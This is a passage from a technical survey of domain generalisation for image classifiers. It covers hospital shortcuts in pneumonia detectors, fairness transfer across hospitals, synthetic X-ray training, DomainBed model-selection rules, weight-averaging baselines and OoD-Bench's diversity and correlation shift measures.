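CXR14 has unusually few old patients. Pneumothorax is more than 20 times as common in CheXpert as in PadChest, and effusion (fluid around the lung) appears in more than a third of CheXpert's images but only 6% of PadChest's. Scanners and image processing also differ between hospitals.

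The rules for labelling X-rays also differ between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used software that labelled an X-ray from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The CXR14 software ignores uncertain mentions, so the same sentence in a report could produce opposite labels at the two hospitals.

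### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained networks on CXR14, Mount Sinai's X-rays, or both, and tested them on new images from the same two hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

| Trained on | CXR14 | Mount Sinai | Indiana | CXR14 and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXR14 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
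| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Both networks trained at a single hospital did worse at the other large hospital than at their own. Their drops at Indiana were not statistically significant, but Indiana has only 39 pneumonia cases, so the test could easily miss a real drop.

The 0.931 in the last column is misleading. Pneumonia labels are on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of CXR14's, so a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every CXR14 image does well on the pooled test set. If a share $p$ of the positive images comes from Mount Sinai and a share $n$ of the negative images comes from CXR14, the rule's AUC is

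$$pn+\tfrac12\big[p(1-n)+(1-p)n\big]=\frac{p+n}{2}.$$

Here $p$ is about 0.92 and $n$ about 0.80, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

Within each hospital, the network trained on both did about as well as the one trained on that hospital alone. Its high pooled score must therefore come from comparing images across hospitals. By the same arithmetic, it ranked Mount Sinai positives above CXR14 negatives in at least about 98% of pairs. This does not help at a single hospital, where all the images being compared come from that hospital.

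A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 CXR14 images and 8,386 of 8,388 images from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient were one strong clue, but removing them would not be enough to hide the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided CXR14 images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

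A model trained at only one hospital can still learn this kind of shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

To test whether networks use the hospital as a shortcut, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied.

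| Pneumonia rate, CXR14 | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks did better on new images from the same two hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease. On images from Indiana, their scores fell, although the confidence intervals overlap. Equalizing disease rates across hospitals works like balancing groups in Waterbirds, but requires only knowing which hospital each image came from.

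Pooling data from unbalanced hospitals can still be worthwhile. The network trained on all the images from both hospitals had the highest AUC at Indiana, 0.815, probably because it learned from a larger and more varied set of X-rays.

### Domain generalisation methods on real and altered data

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ERM with seven other methods. They trained models on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, tested them on PadChest, and chose settings using either held-out images from the two training collections or CXR14. The first two columns of results give the average AUC over eight labels, and the last two give the AUC for pneumonia alone.

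| Method | Eight labels, settings from training collections | Eight labels, settings from CXR14 | Pneumonia, settings from training collections | Pneumonia, settings from CXR14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.697 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.860 | 0.725 | 0.730 |
| IRM | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| VREx | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.719 | 0.712 |
| RVP | 0.847 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.725 |
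| IGA | 0.794 | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.643 |
| CORAL | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.756 | 0.735 |
| MLDG | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.600 | 0.578 |

GroupDRO treats each collection as a group. RVP is a variant of VREx that penalises the standard deviation of the losses, and CORAL makes the mean and covariance of the features similar across collections. IGA is designed to find features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, and MLDG simulates domain shifts during training.

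No method beat ERM consistently. The most promising result is CORAL's 0.038 lead over ERM on pneumonia, but that is smaller than the standard deviation of ERM's score over five repetitions (0.053). An ERM model trained on PadChest reached 0.841, so CORAL recovered less than a third of the performance lost by training on other collections. The test was also hard for methods such as IRM and VREx, because they had only two training collections to compare, both from the United States.

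Zhang and colleagues did find gains over ERM after adding an artificial correlation, but in intensive-care records rather than X-rays. The model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. They gave it an extra input, a copy of the correct answer that was flipped in 0%, 10% and 20% of cases in the three training regions and 90% in the test region. ERM's AUC fell from 0.879 without the extra input to 0.305 with it. The best method, IGA, reached 0.400, still below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

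Model selection mattered more than the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues chose settings on another set of patients, for whom half the copied answers were wrong, ERM scored 0.678 and IRM became the best method with 0.733.

The researchers also added an artificial correlation to the X-rays. By discarding some images, they made pneumonia ten times as common in men as in women in MIMIC-CXR, about three times as common in CheXpert and equally common in PadChest. With settings chosen on the training collections, ERM scored 0.640 on pneumonia, VREx tied with it, and the best method, CORAL, scored 0.653. With settings chosen on CXR14, VREx scored 0.682 and ERM 0.624. So adding an artificial correlation does not guarantee that a debiasing method will beat ERM.

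The successful cases had a single, very strong misleading input whose reliability varied between training regions. Signs of a patient's sex are spread across an X-ray, and differences between hospitals are even harder to isolate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real correlations are subtler than the ones they added, although the change from patient records to images may also have contributed to the difference in results. A gain on artificially altered data shows that a method can reduce reliance on an obvious shortcut, but it is weak evidence that the method will help when a model moves between real hospitals.

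### Matching similar patients across hospitals

CORAL assumes that good features are similar at every hospital. Stricter methods apply this assumption within each class, so that the features of pneumonia cases from Boston resemble those of pneumonia cases from Stanford. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) shows that matching within classes can fail if the mix of patients within a class differs between hospitals.

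Their example can be put in medical terms. Let $s$ be the severity of a disease, where the patient is ill if $s\geq 0$, and let $\alpha$ be an offset that each hospital's scanner adds. The classifier receives $x_1=s+\alpha$ and $x_2=\alpha$. All values are spread evenly over the ranges below.

| | Hospital 1 ($\alpha=1$) | Hospital 2 ($\alpha=2$) | New hospital ($\alpha=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, ill patients | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
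| $s$, healthy patients | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| $x_1$, ill patients | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| $x_1$, healthy patients | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

Within each class, $x_1$ has the same distribution at both training hospitals, so it meets the stricter condition. A cut-off of 1.5 on $x_1$ classifies every training patient correctly but detects only a quarter of the ill patients at the new hospital. The rule that works at every hospital uses $x_1-x_2=s$, whose distribution within each class differs between the training hospitals.

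Mahajan and colleagues therefore match individual examples that share the same causal features and train the network to give them similar representations. On an artificial dataset where they knew the right matches, this method reached 77.8% accuracy in the unseen domain, compared with 57.6% for ERM.

The right matches are usually unknown for X-rays, because different hospitals' collections seldom show the same patient. The MatchDG algorithm starts with random pairs from the same class and improves the matches as it learns. A hybrid version also uses pairs made from an image and an altered copy of it. Mahajan and colleagues describe their methods as competitive with earlier ones on chest X-rays, which is a weaker claim than saying they are clearly better.

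### Fair at home, less fair elsewhere

The most direct test of model transfer is by Yang and colleagues, who trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR and then tested them at other hospitals without retraining. The networks covered four labels (pneumothorax, effusion, enlarged heart and "no finding") and four demographic attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined). For each pair of label and attribute, they trained six algorithms, each with 12 settings and three random seeds per setting.

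The algorithms were ERM, group resampling, GroupDRO, DANN, CDANN and a moving average of the network's weights. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the classifier's features, and trains the classifier to make those predictions fail. CDANN is a class-conditional version of DANN. Here both methods are used to remove demographic information, whereas Mahajan and colleagues tested them for removing differences between domains.

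For each disease, Yang and colleagues measured the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients whom the classifier misses:

$$G=\text{FNR}_a-\text{FNR}_b$$

FNR is the false-negative rate. For "no finding", the false-positive rate was used instead, since the harmful mistake there is to call an ill patient healthy. Patients over 80 were compared with those aged 18 to 40, Black patients with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men. Unlike worst-group accuracy, the gap between two groups can be zero when a classifier does equally badly for both.

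Debiasing worked at the home hospital. For an enlarged heart, ERM had a 20-point gap between the two age groups, and GroupDRO and DANN closed it at a similar AUC. However, for "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies).

Networks with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC at the other hospitals too. Fairness transferred much less reliably. The correlation between networks' fairness gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere was negative for five of the 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute, and positive but below 0.5 for another three. A network's gap in Boston was therefore a reasonable guide to its gap elsewhere for only half of the combinations. For example, the correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination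 of sex and race.

The definition of the gap helps to explain why. If $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$ are the changes in each group's error rate after the move, then

$$G_{\text{new}}=G_{\text{home}}+\Delta_a-\Delta_b.$$

Debiasing at the home hospital can make $G_{\text{home}}$ small, but the gap at the new hospital also depends on how differently the move affects the two groups. In one example, Yang and colleagues trained an ERM network to predict "no finding" on CheXpert and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. The false-positive rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew from nearly zero to 3.2 points.

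Despite the number of networks, CXR14 itself provides limited evidence. Of the external collections, only CheXpert records race, so CXR14 could contribute only to the age and sex results. CXR14 has about 1,000 images of patients over 80. If pneumothorax is as common among them as in the whole collection, a missed-case rate for that group would be based on fewer than 50 positive images.

Yang and colleagues also appear to have chosen a separate decision threshold for each collection by maximising a score that combines precision and recall. A hospital without its own labelled X-rays could not do this, and its gaps might differ.

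The correlations pool networks from all six algorithms, so they can't be used to determine whether debiased networks were fairer than ERM networks elsewhere. To compare the algorithms, Yang and colleagues took the network with the smallest home gap from each one and tested it in 42 combinations of external collection, label and attribute. They compared its gap with that of the fairest network available for each combination. On average, DANN's gap was the closest to the fairest network's, and closer than ERM's.

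They also compared eight rules that use only the home hospital's data to choose among networks of nearly equal AUC. Choosing the network whose features contained the least information about a patient's group led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at home. This may be because a network with little information about age or sex is less affected when the relation between these attributes and the disease changes.

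Both results have extremely small P values, down to about $10^{-117}$. A rank test on 42 combinations could not produce values that small, so the tests probably compared 1,000 random resamples of the results, and using more resamples would have made the P values even smaller. The advantage of removing group information seems promising, but the evidence for it is weaker than such small P values would normally indicate.

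### Training on synthetic X-rays

Another approach changes the training images instead of the algorithm. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues trained an image generator, RoentGen-v2, on about 68,000 X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR. They then used it to generate images from each report for eight kinds of patient, covering both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. After discarding images that did not match the requested patient, they had 565,154 synthetic X-rays. Sex and race predict disease much less in this set because the same findings appear with every combination of the two.

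The researchers compared a classifier trained on 66,000 real X-rays with three alternatives. The table gives the average AUC over several labels.

| Test collection | Real only | Synthetic only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| CXR14 | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
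| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Training on synthetic images and then on real ones gave the best score on every collection, and the improvement over training on real images alone was largest on CXR14. The classifier trained only on synthetic images beat the one trained only on real images on three of the four external collections, though it did slightly worse on MIMIC-CXR.

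Some differences between patient groups also shrank. Moroianu and colleagues grouped patients by sex and age and compared how often the classifier called ill patients in each group healthy. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 61 to 52 points on MIMIC-CXR, from 35 to 27 on CXR14 and from 60 to 49 on PadChest. By this measure, fairness improved both at the training hospital and elsewhere, although the remaining gaps are large. The difference in AUC between the best and worst groups, however, grew slightly on PadChest.

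It is uncertain how much of this comes from balancing the patients. The best classifier trained on more than 600,000 X-rays in total, while the real-only one was pretrained on ImageNet photographs and then trained on 66,000 X-rays. The comparison does not include an equally large synthetic set with the original mix of patients, which would separate the effect of balance from the effect of quantity. More training images may help on their own. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, mentions a model whose external AUC rose from 0.836 to 0.933 with images from an older kind of generator.

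RoentGen-v2 was trained only on Boston X-rays, so it cannot be expected to reproduce images from scanners in Bethesda or Alicante. Its images also inherit labels that software extracted from the Boston reports. Training on synthetic images can weaken the link between patient group and disease, but it does not remove differences in how hospitals take X-rays or record diagnoses.

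## DomainBed: many methods under one protocol

In Zhang and colleagues' hospital experiments, the choice of settings sometimes mattered more than the algorithm. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had earlier raised the same problem for image benchmarks. Researchers working on domain generalisation used different networks and tuned them in different ways, and some did not explain how they chose their hyperparameters, so they may have used the test domain to choose them.

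Such differences can easily be larger than the effect of a method. On PACS, plain ERM scored 79.1% with a ResNet-18 and 85.5% with a ResNet-50. A paper that compared its own ResNet-50 results with a published ResNet-18 baseline could report a gain of six points even if its method had no effect.

DomainBed is Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's public framework for running many methods under the same conditions. They began with nine algorithms. The version they published in 2021 covers 14 algorithms and seven datasets, and they trained 58,000 networks for it. The datasets are PACS, VLCS, Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST (digits turned by up to 75 degrees), OfficeHome, Terra Incognita (four camera-trap sites) and DomainNet (586,575 pictures in six styles).

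### Three rules for choosing settings

For each algorithm and held-out domain, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of any penalty. It splits every domain into parts of 80% and 20%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the study three times with new settings, splits and starting weights, so their error bars include chance variation in the search.

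The DomainBed paper then compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations. The table shows how each rule works when sketches are the test domain in PACS.

| Rule | Pictures used to choose settings | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | The smaller parts of the photographs, paintings and cartoons | Sketches resemble the training pictures |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Each training style in turn, after training on the other two | Sketches differ from the training styles much as those differ from one another |
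| Test-domain validation ("oracle") | The smaller part of the sketches | None about how the domains are related |

Under every rule, the final score comes from the larger part of the sketches, about 3,140 pictures. The oracle rule checks each combination only once, at the end of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this rule a valid benchmarking method, because it uses labelled pictures from the test domain. It does give some idea of what a method could achieve with better settings. They recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings.

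### What the methods align, mix or remove

CORAL, MMD and DANN all try to make a network's features similar across the training domains. For domains $i$ and $j$, CORAL adds a penalty proportional to

$$\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2+\|C_i-C_j\|_F^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the features in a domain and $C$ is their covariance matrix. Two domains can agree on both and still differ in other ways. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, compares the whole distributions with a similarity function $k$:

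$$\mathbb{E}\,k(z_i,z_i')+\mathbb{E}\,k(z_j,z_j')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_i,z_j)$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the features of two random pictures from domain $i$. The penalty is zero if pictures from different domains are as similar, on average, as pictures from the same domain. DANN uses its second network instead of a fixed measure of similarity. Here that network is trained to identify the training domain rather than the patient's group.

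Alignment can do harm when the mix of classes differs between domains. Chairs are much more common in SUN09 than in the other VLCS collections, so features used to recognise chairs should differ between them, but all three methods penalise that difference. CDANN avoids this by aligning features within each class.

Mixup trains on blends of pictures from two domains, with labels blended in the same proportion:

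$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, a photographed dog and a cartoon horse become an image labelled 70% dog and 30% horse.

MLDG rehearses the shift during training. It treats some training domains as a practice training set with loss $F$ and another as a practice test set with loss $G$, and minimises

$$F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big)\approx F(\theta)+\beta\,G(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta).$$

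The last term rewards parameters for which a step that improves one domain also improves the other.

SagNet and RSC try to remove cues. SagNet randomises the style of a picture's features, such as the average and spread of each feature channel, while keeping its content and label. RSC repeatedly switches off the features that respond most strongly (the top third by default), so the network has to use other evidence for the label.

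In DomainBed, as in the hospital experiments, GroupDRO treats each training domain as a group. It therefore minimises the loss on the training domain where loss is highest, and gives no extra weight to rare combinations of label and background. When sketches are held out, it may put more weight on cartoons if their loss is highest. This protects against a change in the proportions of photographs, paintings and cartoons, but the protection doesn't extend to sketches, which are a new domain.

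### Scores on PACS, VLCS and Colored MNIST

These are the results with training-domain validation. Each score is an average over the held-out domains, followed by its standard error.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 0.2% | 77.5 ± 0.4% | 51.5 ± 0.1% |
| GroupDRO | 84.4 ± 0.8% | 76.7 ± 0.6% | 52.1 ± 0.0% |
| IRM | 83.5 ± 0.8% | 78.5 ± 0.5% | 52.0 ± 0.1% |
| VREx | 84.9 ± 0.6% | 78.3 ± 0.2% | 51.8 ± 0.1% |
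| CORAL | 86.2 ± 0.3% | 78.8 ± 0.6% | 51.5 ± 0.1% |

CORAL had the highest average over all seven datasets, 67.5%, compared with 66.6% for ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules, but in their results CORAL led by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. They also report that no improvement was statistically significant. They presumably mean the averages, since CORAL beat ERM by 2.2 points on OfficeHome, with standard errors of 0.3.

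ERM's strong results are partly due to its ResNet-50 network and to data augmentation. DomainBed randomly crops, flips and recolours the training images, and sometimes turns them grey. This augmentation raised ERM's score by 2.3 points on PACS but lowered it by 1.1 on VLCS, perhaps because colour is a less reliable cue across the styles in PACS than across the photo collections in VLCS.

Many methods scored close to ERM, which is also unsurprising. A random search can yield a penalty so weak that the method is practically ERM, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give this as the reason most of the methods can match ERM.

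Across the 14 methods, the correlation between the PACS and VLCS averages is only about 0.02. IRM, for example, ranked third on VLCS but second from last on PACS. However, the methods' VLCS scores differ by little more than their standard errors, so noise could hide a real relationship.

### Why Colored MNIST depends on model selection

The Colored MNIST average hides important differences between test domains. DomainBed holds out each of the three domains in turn, and only one of them reverses the usual relation between colour and label. When that domain is in the training data, colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data, so ERM learns the digits and scores 72% to 73% on the held-out domain. The next table gives the accuracy when the reversed domain is the test domain.

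| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 ± 0.1% | 10.0 ± 0.0% | 28.7 ± 0.5% |
| GroupDRO | 10.0 ± 0.2% | 10.2 ± 0.1% | 36.8 ± 2.8% |
| IRM | 10.2 ± 0.3% | 23.1 ± 10.7% | 58.5 ± 3.3% |
| VREx | 10.2 ± 0.0% | 10.1 ± 0.0% | 55.2 ± 4.0% |
| CORAL | 9.9 ± 0.1% | 10.2 ± 0.1% | 31.1 ± 1.6% |

On validation images from the two training domains, colour still predicts the label better than the digit does. Training-domain validation therefore rules out the settings that would let IRM and VREx learn the digits.

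Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation has the same problem, because colour carries over between the two training domains too. It also leaves IRM and VREx with no second domain to compare, because each trial network trains on only one of the two.

If the reversed domain is in the training data, cross-validation fails in another way. A network that learns to use colour in one domain is only 10% to 20% accurate in the other, so a setting that leaves the network guessing at random scores higher. This is probably why ERM's accuracy on each of the two ordinary domains dropped to 50% under this rule.

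IRM and VREx clearly beat ERM only with the oracle rule, and even then their accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. IRM's 58.5% is lower than the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported. This may be partly because DomainBed's search draws the penalty strength between 0.1 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, so only about one draw in 20 exceeds 50,000. The original experiments used about 91,000.

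Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, notes that most domain generalization methods beat ERM on toy problems like Colored MNIST and contrasts this with DomainBed's results on realistic data. In DomainBed, the methods beat ERM on Colored MNIST only with labelled images from the test domain.

Even under the oracle rule, success on Colored MNIST did not reliably predict success on the other datasets. IRM had the highest average on Colored MNIST (67.7%) but the lowest of all 14 methods on both PACS (84.5%) and VLCS (76.9%). VREx, however, was second on Colored MNIST and tied for first on PACS.

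### Weight averaging and better-tuned baselines

Larger gains on PACS have come from improving ordinary training. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages a network's weights over many training steps. It includes every step from when the loss on held-out training-domain pictures stops falling until that loss has clearly risen again.

The aim is to find a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Cha and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the test loss is below

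$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\leq\gamma}\hat R_{\text{train}}(\theta+\Delta)+\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\operatorname{Div}(P_d,P_{\text{test}})+\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights, $m$ is the number of training domains, and $\varepsilon$ depends on the size of the network and the training set. Div measures how different two domains are and is at most 2. It must be close to 2 for photographs and sketches, which are very easy to tell apart. If every training domain is that different from the test domain, the middle term is close to 1. The proof assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so the bound then guarantees almost nothing, and the case for SWAD on PACS is mainly experimental.

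SWAD scored 88.1% on PACS and 79.1% on VLCS, 2.6 and 1.6 points above ERM in DomainBed. Its average over DomainBed's five non-MNIST datasets was 66.9%, 3.6 points higher than ERM's. Adding CORAL raised that average by only 0.4 points and slightly lowered the VLCS score.

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) improve the baseline further. They train until accuracy on validation data stops improving, then retrain on all the data, including the validation images. They also average the weights, train the new final layer before the rest of the network, and start from ImageNet weights trained with stronger image augmentation. Like SWAD, ERM++ has no penalty for differences between domains.

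The table gives their results with a ResNet-50. MIRO keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network, and DiWA averages the weights from several training runs.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.2% | 77.3% | 64.2% |
| ERM with MIRO | 85.4% | 79.0% | 65.9% |
| ERM with DiWA | 89.0% | 78.6% | 68.0% |
| ERM++ | 89.8% | 78.0% | 68.9% |
| ERM++ with MIRO | 88.8% | 77.9% | 69.4% |
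| ERM++ with DiWA | 90.0% | 78.6% | 69.3% |

MIRO's advantage shrank from 1.7 points over ERM to 0.5 over ERM++, and DiWA's from 3.8 to 0.4. On PACS, MIRO improved ERM but made ERM++ worse. Some of the reported gains therefore overlap with those from better ordinary training.

ERM++ has an advantage in this comparison because it starts from better weights than the methods built on plain ERM. Its improvement also depends on the dataset, with a gain of 5.6 points on PACS but only 0.7 on VLCS, where SWAD alone did better.

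### Resistance to label noise

*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) examines whether methods such as IRM and VREx have an advantage that standard benchmarks miss. It argues that wrong labels make ERM rely more on spurious features, and that some domain generalisation methods resist this effect.

Label noise can make a network more likely to rely on a shortcut. Suppose the background matches the true class in 950 of 1,000 pictures. With correct labels, a network that uses the background must memorise 50 exceptions to fit the training set, while one that recognises the object has none to memorise. If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, the network must memorise 275 exceptions using the background and 250 using the object. The object's advantage has halved from 50 exceptions to 25, so the network may now use the background if it is easier to learn.

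The methods resisted noise in theory, and this improved their results in synthetic experiments, but they did not reliably outscore ERM on real datasets, possibly because spurious features harm ERM less in those datasets than in the synthetic ones. Lu and Wang cite the same work as finding that noise degrades these methods too, which is consistent with the methods degrading less than ERM in some settings.

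If resistance to noise mattered much in practice, the methods should do better relative to ERM on VLCS, which has many ambiguous labels, than on PACS. DomainBed provides weak evidence of this. IRM, VREx, GroupDRO and CORAL all compared more favourably with ERM on VLCS than on PACS under both training-domain validation and leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. With the oracle rule, however, GroupDRO and CORAL compared more favourably on PACS, so the pattern may be due to chance or to how the rules choose settings. The ambiguity in VLCS labels also depends on the collection, unlike random label flips.

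### Equal settings in 2026

Researchers continue to claim that new methods outperform earlier ones. Yeom and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for RC-ALIGN, which combines alignment within classes with practice shifts like those in MLDG. They argue that ERM is insufficient because a model can lower its training loss by using shortcuts that make its features differ more in a new domain. That is a plausible reason to add a penalty, but experiments are needed to show whether the penalty helps more than better ordinary training.

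In 2026, Chen and Seghouane reran ERM and 12 competing methods with the same ResNet-50, batch size, dropout rate and number of training steps. ERM averaged 68.7% over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. Only two competitors did better, CDANN with 68.9% and RDM, a 2024 method, with 69.4%. CORAL, the best method in DomainBed, averaged 66.9%.

The results again depended on the dataset. Nine of the 12 methods beat ERM on VLCS, but only two did on PACS. URM, another 2024 method, had the highest VLCS score of the 12 (77.1%) and the lowest PACS score (81.4%). Across all 13 methods, including ERM, the correlation between VLCS and PACS scores is about −0.3, which is too weak to be reliable with so few methods. The methods may also look better on VLCS because ERM's score there was low by chance. It was 74.5%, three points less than in DomainBed.

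Using the same fixed configuration for every method can understate a method's accuracy, because a learning rate or training length that suits ERM may not suit CORAL. DomainBed's random search is fairer, but its 20 trials cover a method with one setting to tune more thoroughly than a method with six. Chen and Seghouane searched for the best architecture only for their own methods. The best of these, CPCNet, averaged 69.5%, 0.8 points above ERM, and some of that lead may come from the extra search.

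## OoD-Bench: which kind of shift each dataset contains

In DomainBed, an algorithm's score on PACS did not predict its score on VLCS, and no algorithm beat ERM consistently. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) proposed that this is because image datasets contain two kinds of shift, diversity shift and correlation shift, and most algorithms beat ERM on at most one of them. They gave a formula for each shift, estimated both in eleven datasets, and ran 16 algorithms (including ERM) on seven of those datasets.

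### Two formulas

Let $z$ be a value of some feature that does not determine the label, such as a colour. Its probability is $p(z)$ in the training data and $q(z)$ in the test data. Ye and colleagues divide these values into a set $\mathcal S$ that occurs in only one of the two datasets and a set $\mathcal T$ that occurs in both. The two shifts are

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}\big|p(z)-q(z)\big|\,dz,$$

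$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

The square root keeps values that are rare in either dataset from counting for much.

As an example, take digits in three colours and two classes. The numbers are invented.

| Colour | Share of training images | Share of test images | Class 1 among training images | Class 1 among test images |
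|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Green | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |

Only blue is missing from one of the datasets, so

$$D_{\text{div}}=\tfrac12\,|0-0.5|=0.25.$$

Red and green occur in both. For each of them, the probabilities of the two classes change by 0.8, which makes 1.6 in total, and

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\times2\times\sqrt{0.5\times0.25}\times1.6\approx0.57.$$

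Half of the test images are blue, but the diversity shift is only 0.25 because every training colour occurs in the test data. It would reach 1 only if the training and test data shared no colours.

If there were no blue images and red and green were equally common in both datasets, the correlation shift would be 0.8. Adding blue lowers it to 0.57, although the link between red, green and the label reverses just as completely. This trade-off is built into the definitions. On $\mathcal S$ either $p$ or $q$ is zero, so $D_{\text{div}}$ is half the total probability there, and

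$$D_{\text{cor}}\leq\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p\,q}\,dz\leq\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}(p+q)\,dz=1-D_{\text{div}}.$$

The two shifts therefore cannot add up to more than 1. A dataset with a large diversity shift must have a small correlation shift, even if some of its features relate to the label in a misleading way.

### Estimating the shifts from images

Nobody has a list of the non-causal features in a real photograph, so Ye and colleagues train a network to find features that differ between the datasets:

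1. The network learns to tell whether an image comes from the training or the test data. It receives the label as well as the image, and each label is equally common in both datasets. The label matters in Colored MNIST, where about half the digits are red in every domain. Colour alone cannot identify the domain there, but colour and label together can.
2. The network reduces each image to eight numbers. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every example and adds the curves up, turns these into estimates of $p$ and $q$.
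3. The program draws 10,000 points from the combined density. It assigns a point to $\mathcal S$ if either density is below $10^{-12}$, and to $\mathcal T$ if both are above $5\times10^{-4}$.
4. It averages the terms of the two formulas over these points, using a separate density for each label in the correlation formula.

Points between the two thresholds count towards neither shift. The upper threshold is high. A standard normal distribution in eight dimensions has a density of about $6.4\times10^{-4}$ at its centre, so features distributed this way would almost never count as shared. A network's features usually cluster more tightly, but the method may still miss some correlation shift.

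Colored MNIST provides a check on the estimates because its true correlation shift can be calculated directly. With two equally common colours, it is the difference between the rates at which colour matches the label in the two datasets. True differences of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produced estimates of 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00, which are in the right order but slightly low. When the test digits were nearly all blue and the training digits had no blue, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93. Two general distance measures that Ye and colleagues tried on the same images barely changed when the correlation did.

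The table lists the estimates for the datasets used to compare algorithms, followed by four others. The last column shows the result of applying the correlation formula directly to the published group shares, assuming that colour, gender or surroundings is the only feature that shifts.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Correlation shift from group shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | |
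| OfficeHome | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 | 0.75 |
| CelebA | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 0.44 |
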